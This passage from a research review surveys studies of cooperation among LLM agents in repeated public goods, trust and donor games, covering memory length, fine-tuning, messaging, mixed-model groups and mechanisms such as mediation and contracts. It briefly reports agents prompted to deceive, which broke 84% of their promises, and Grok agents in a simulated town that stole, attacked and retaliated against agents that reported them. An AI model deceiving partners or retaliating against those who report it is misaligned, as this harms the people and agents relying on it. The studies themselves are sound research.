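Giving players unequal memories produced less consistent results. In the trust game, when a player that could see 2 past rounds played against a copy that could see 80, the short-memory player cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. But the two roles in this game have different payoffs and the short-memory player always had the same role, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

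In the public goods game, a lone GPT-OSS-20B player with a short memory contributed 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for its two long-memory partners. Liu and colleagues describe distrust as spreading through such groups. Llama-4-Scout does not fit this description, because its groups contributed more often when two players had long memories (90 per cent of the time) than when all three had short ones (83 per cent). The rate was 46 per cent when all three had long memories.

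With 80 visible rounds, removing the written reasoning raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in four. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 7 to 100 per cent. But GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in that game still fell without written reasoning, from 91 per cent with two visible rounds to 2 per cent with 80, so written reasoning is not necessary for the decline.

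Answering without reasons can also make a model insensitive to the record. Gemma contributed nothing to the public good with either 2 or 80 visible rounds, and cooperated fully in the traveler's dilemma with both. Neither result involves forgiveness. (The runs without reasoning at three visible rounds look wrong. Gemma's contributions jump from 0 to 79 per cent and back to 0 at five rounds, and other models show similar jumps toward their results with reasoning. Those runs may have used the wrong prompt.)

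### Training and messages that restore cooperation

If models stop cooperating because they stop looking ahead, training them to look ahead should help. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected reasons that six models had written in the public goods game. They used Llama-3.3-70B to select the most forward-looking ones, regardless of what the player then did, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of them.

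With 80 visible rounds, its public goods contributions rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. Cooperation also rose in three games not used in training: from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 in the trust game, and from 16.6 to 95.9 in the traveler's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma remained unstable: at some history lengths, 12 to 25 per cent of runs still collapsed into defection.

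Forward-looking reasoning may not have caused the improvement. Because 98 per cent of the selected examples ended in a contribution, Mistral may have learned only to cooperate. It did not just learn to repeat a label, since the cooperative options in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma had different labels. But a general habit of cooperating would carry over to new games just as well as a habit of thinking ahead.

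Nearly perfect cooperation between copies is consistent with both explanations, but two further tests could separate them. One would train a second copy on reasoning that ignores future consequences but leads to contributions equally often. The other would pair the trained model with a partner that always defects. A model that thinks about consequences should eventually stop cooperating, whereas one that has only learned to cooperate would keep cooperating and be exploited.

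Tirapongprasert and colleagues also let the Gemma copies write to each other, without any training. The chance that a player returned to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent. If that chance stayed constant from round to round, a player would take about 11 rounds on average to cooperate again without messages, and between four and five with them.

In one silent game, a player defected in round 6 to test the other. After that, one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating. In one game with messages, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

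Apologies can restore cooperation only if the players' messages are honest. Players with the ordinary prompt broke about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, while players told to deceive broke 84 per cent. Partners of these deceptive players therefore have no good reason to forgive them when they apologise.

### People with short and long memories

People can also cooperate less when they are shown more of their past interactions. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students in Beijing play 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Partners were anonymous and changed at random, so students could not track them on their own. The screen showed what the two players had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings.

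When students saw no history, cooperation fell to about 10 per cent. It was highest, at about 60 per cent, when they saw two past meetings, and significantly lower when they saw four. Past defections affected them more than past cooperation did. If the record showed only defection, they were less likely to try cooperating again when it covered two to four meetings than when it covered one.

A longer record had a benefit too, because students were less likely to betray a partner with whom they had always cooperated. Ma and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula for the chance that a conditional cooperator cooperates:

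chance = (k/L)^(0.0969 × L) × (1 − 0.3001^L)

L is the number of meetings shown, and k is the number in which the partner cooperated. If the partner always cooperated, the chance is 91 per cent with two meetings and 99 per cent with four. If the partner cooperated in half of them, it is 80 per cent with two and 76 per cent with four. Showing more meetings thus makes cooperation more likely to continue when the partner has always cooperated, but harder to restore when the partner has defected in some of them. The models in the trust game showed a similar pattern when Liu and colleagues replaced their records.

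The similarity does not extend to the size of the effect. The students saw at most four past meetings, while many of the models' largest declines came at ten or more. Nobody saw a written list of 80 rounds, so the experiment cannot show whether people's cooperation would fall as far as the models' did.

### Withdrawal and paid retaliation

Players in these games can retaliate only by withdrawing cooperation, because none of the games lets a player pay to punish. Withdrawing can be profitable. In the game that GPT-4 played, if the other player defects again, a player earns 5 points by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Paid retaliation always lowers the punisher's own payoff at first, so a model that readily withdraws cooperation may still be unwilling to pay to punish. Teo's near-zero correlations for paid retaliation don't establish whether models are unwilling to pay, because the models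 may not have known that anyone had punished them.

Withdrawal can also spread, because it hurts the remaining contributors. In the three-player public goods game, if one player free rides and a second withdraws in retaliation, the last contributor earns 0.5 points, less than the 1 point everyone would earn if nobody contributed. That player has a strong reason to stop as well.

Paid retaliation could still be more destructive if it turned into a feud. In the sixteen-city game, ending all contributions costs each player 12 tokens a round. Four players who keep contributing fully lose just as much if each spends three tokens a round on punishment and the punishment is spread equally among them. Researchers could test whether models would start such a feud by adapting the scripted test for paid retaliation so that it names the punisher and keeps the punishment visible for either two or ten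 rounds.

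## Mixed groups, successive generations and cooperation rules

Most of the long games so far were played between copies of one model, which share whatever norm their training gave them. Deployed agents will also interact with models that were trained differently. A cooperative agent may then start to behave more like its partners, or its users may replace it with an agent that earns more.

### GPT-4o and o1 in the same group

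Li and Shirado, who found that GPT-4o contributed far more often than the reasoning model o1 in one-shot games, also had the two models play together in groups. Each group of four played ten rounds of the same public goods game, with a return of 0.5 and 100 new points per player each round. The groups ranged from four GPT-4o players to four o1 players, and each of the five combinations played 100 games. The prompt did not include the number of rounds. After each round, it gave each player the number of others who had contributed and the player's own earnings.

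Groups of GPT-4o contributed almost every time, and groups of o1 about 20 per cent of the time. Their average earnings were 3,932 and 740 points respectively, which seem to be a group's total gain on top of its endowments. Four contributors turn 400 points into 800 in a round, so a group can gain at most 4,000 points in ten rounds and would gain 740 by contributing 18.5 per cent of the time.

In mixed groups, the two models behaved more alike. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, especially with more o1 players in the group, while o1 contributed more than it did among copies of itself. o1 lowered GPT-4o's contributions more than GPT-4o raised o1's. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95 per cent and o1 at 20, an average of 57.5 per cent, but the group ended below 50.

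In any round, a player who keeps its points ends with 100 more than a groupmate who contributes, so o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups. But groups with more o1 players earned less in total. A user comparing agents within one group would therefore choose o1, even though a company comparing whole groups would choose GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's high contributions did not last, but this does not prove that it lost its norm. It may have been a conditional cooperator all along, which a group made up only of GPT-4o would rarely reveal. Players could not punish and did not know who had contributed, so GPT-4o could respond to o1 only by withholding contributions from the whole group. Both models are from OpenAI and neither is recent, so other mixtures of models may behave differently.

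### Passing strategies to the next generation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early study of what happens when higher earners replace lower earners. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and play a donor game for twelve rounds. In each pair, the donor can give up any number of units, and the recipient gets twice that number. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favor.

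The donor sees what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the agent who received those units had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The earlier rounds help the donor distinguish a free rider from an agent that refused to help one.

After each game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and write their own. This repeats for ten generations. The model's weights never change, so norms can pass between generations only as text in a prompt. If everyone always gave everything, half the players would have 30 units after the first round, and that amount would double in each of the remaining eleven rounds. The final average, including the half left with nothing, would be 30,720 units.

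In another version, donors could also spend units to punish the recipient, who lost two units for each one spent. Vallinder and Hughes ran each version five times per model.

| Model | Over ten generations, without punishment | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment on final resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation grew in three of five runs | 0.06% | Somewhat higher |
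| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little lasting change; several runs rose, then crashed | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | Resources fell in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their units, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs to start above some threshold, although five runs are too few to locate one.

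The Gemini agents punished so often that they made themselves poorer. The Claude agents did better when they could punish, but they punished only a handful of times across all five runs, so the punishments themselves can hardly explain the gain. The threat of punishment might, because the prompt warned agents that others could punish them. The gain could also be due to chance, since results varied widely between the Claude runs.

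The changes over generations may not be due to selection either. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have rewritten the advice to fit its own tendencies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a condition in which strategies are passed on without selection, to separate the two effects. If rewriting explains much of the change, a norm passed on in text may not last when a model with different training inherits it.

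### Newer models and mixed populations

The closest follow-up with newer models, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), uses the prisoner's dilemma instead of the donor game. Four models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Each population of twelve agents used strategies from one model, and the more successful attitudes spread until one took over. When the three attitudes started equally common, the aggressive one took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, less than the 33 per cent expected by chance.

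GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive. In the earlier donor game, Claude ranked first and GPT-4o last, so that ranking of developers did not hold for these models and this game.

Mistakes made cooperation much harder to sustain. In another test, eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, so aggression would have had a 67 per cent chance of taking over without selection. With the standard prompt, it took over in 12 to 36 per cent of runs when moves were reliable, and in 52 to 63 per cent when one move in ten was reversed at random. Selection still worked slightly against aggression when moves could be reversed, but cooperators lost most of their advantage.

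In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed models from three companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies as computer programs, some for users who wanted a selfish agent and some for users who wanted one that served the group. The programs received only the number of players who had cooperated, so they could not single out a free rider.

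The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After four games, each user compared earnings with another randomly chosen user and might copy that user's choices. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if both had earned the same, and up to 73 per cent if the other had earned more. The table shows the results after about 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the best.

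| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups can protect cooperation because some, by chance, contain only group-minded agents and earn a great deal, which almost never happens in larger groups.

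In the public goods game, however, larger groups also have a lower return on contributions. The pool always doubles, so the return on a contribution is 0.5 in a group of 4 and only 0.03 in a group of 64. A player who contributes therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group. The collective-risk game is a useful comparison because everyone gets the same benefit at any group size if at least half the players contribute. Welfare fell there too, but less sharply.

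Users in this simulation switched attitudes by changing a prompt. An agent trained to cooperate might hold to its norm more firmly, but users could still switch to a different agent.

### Four rules that can make cooperation pay

Another way to protect cooperation is to change the rules so that even selfish agents gain from it. Tewolde and colleagues tested four such rules on the same six recent models, which had nearly always defected in one-shot dilemmas when told to maximize their own points. In their public goods game, three players have one unit each, and every unit contributed returns 0.5 to each player. Each earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do, while a lone free rider earns 2.

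- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, so a free rider's gain of 0.5 now can cost it 0.5 in every later round.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners each round but can see what those partners did in up to three earlier rounds. In a fuller version, they also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. It might contribute for everyone if all three delegate, and otherwise keep the units of those who did. If the other two delegate, a player then earns 1.5 by joining them and 1 by refusing and keeping its unit.
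- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose anyone who keeps a unit must pay 0.3 to each of the other two. Keeping the unit still saves 0.5 but now costs 0.6, so contributing pays better whatever the others do.

Tewolde and colleagues had the models propose mediators and contracts and vote on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the players achieved, averaged over four games: the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the last column, models that earned more than average became more common over 1,000 simulated steps.

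| Rule | Equal mix of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four rules can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Repetition and mediation are hard to rank because the reported margins are 14 and 8 percentage points.

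Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought little reward. Showing the models more information also seemed to make results worse. In the donor game, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated more when they could see three earlier rounds instead of one. This may be because they had ten generations to develop a way of using the information.

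Contracts produced the largest total gain, but the models did not always benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash (without thinking) earned 114 per cent of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Cooperation increased because the models that used the rules badly became rarer, not because any model learned during selection. Without any rule, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. Competition between agents can therefore favor or eliminate cooperation, depending on the rules.

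### Markets, sanctions and dishonest enforcers

Mediation also did well in a more complicated setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market in which 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents traded goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. As they increased the number of disruptive agents, mediation did best of the eight conditions they compared, one of which let agents pay to sanction each other. They then refined the disruptive agents' prompts to attack the mediated market. The best attack lowered honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent, but trading continued.

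Sanctions did not come first in the market, which is consistent with the donor game, where paid punishment impoverished the Gemini agents and made little difference to the GPT-4o agents. But the ordinary traders in the market were all copies of one model, told to care only about their own earnings, so agents with a norm of punishing free riders might have used sanctions better.

Sanctions did little to change the main offender's behavior in the simulated town of *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). The agents, all run by versions of Grok, could steal, attack each other and report crimes. In one of the studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the offender's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also retaliated against the agents who had reported them, which makes reporting risky. However, the main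 offender's prompt had encouraged its crimes, so the sanctions had to override a prompt, which is harder than changing a model's ordinary habits.

Blocking crimes before they took effect worked every time, but only when the system's operator was honest. When one organization controlled the system and cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The victims kept filing reports and did not retaliate. A shared record that every organization could check prevented both the crimes and the false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the technology behind this record, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators and contracts that also depend on honest enforcement, which the researchers assumed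 in their experiment.

The town is based on Emergence World, an earlier simulation that included a town with models from several companies. Three of the ten agents in that mixed town survived 15 days. All ten survived in the Gemini town, and none did in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns. Each town ran only once, so these results can't show whether mixing models raised or lowered survival.

### From games to teamwork

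Game results would be more useful to developers if they predicted how agents behave on work tasks. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* tested whether they do, using 41 open models. The models played six games, then worked in teams that analyzed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget.

Models that took more from the common pool in a team production game wrote reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave one standard deviation more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that scored 0.15 higher for quality, but 0.05 lower for accuracy and 0.27 lower for completeness, all on scales from 0 to 1.

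Although there are 3,473 test conditions, each model has only one profile, which weakens the evidence for these links. The analysis controls for model size, three benchmark scores and whether the model is a thinking variant, but an unmeasured trait could still affect both how a model plays and how well it writes reports. Some effects are also hard to separate. Taking more from a shared resource in the game without sanctions predicted much higher quality (+0.65), while taking more in the game with sanctions predicted much lower quality (−0.52). Opposite effects of this size often appear when two measures overlap heavily. So a developer can't assume that training a model to contribute more in a public goods game will make it a better teammate.

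### How much depends on norms and how much on rules

The experiments by Tewolde and colleagues allow a rough comparison between changing the rule and changing the mix of models. With an equal mix, moving from no rule to contracts raised the share of the possible gain by 73 percentage points. Replacing the equal mix with the models that selection favored raised the share by 40 points when the rule was repetition and lowered it by 5 points when there was no rule.

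Li and Shirado kept the rules the same and changed only the models. Groups of GPT-4o achieved 98 per cent of the possible gain, and groups of o1 about 19 per cent. The relative influence of norms and rules therefore varies. The choice of model matters a great deal when some models contribute and others don't, but very little when all of them defect.

Differences between models can also reflect skill rather than norms. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, so their results depend largely on skill. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it had identified delegating as the best choice. Training for cooperation should therefore give models practice in using rules such as mediation, as well as make them willing to cooperate. An experiment could separate skill from norms by training copies of one model toward different norms and testing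 each copy under every rule, with no stated goal.

Trained norms may matter most in situations that rules don't cover. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts can't cover every situation, no rule can fully close the gap between selfish play and the best result for the group. Agents that also value the group's welfare can close it.

However, such agents are easy to exploit if they cooperate with everyone. In an anonymous group of 64, even a reciprocating agent could not withhold cooperation from free riders without also withholding it from the other members. Training may be enough to sustain cooperation between a few agents that can recognize one another, but large anonymous groups probably also need rules that identify free riders or make free riding unprofitable.
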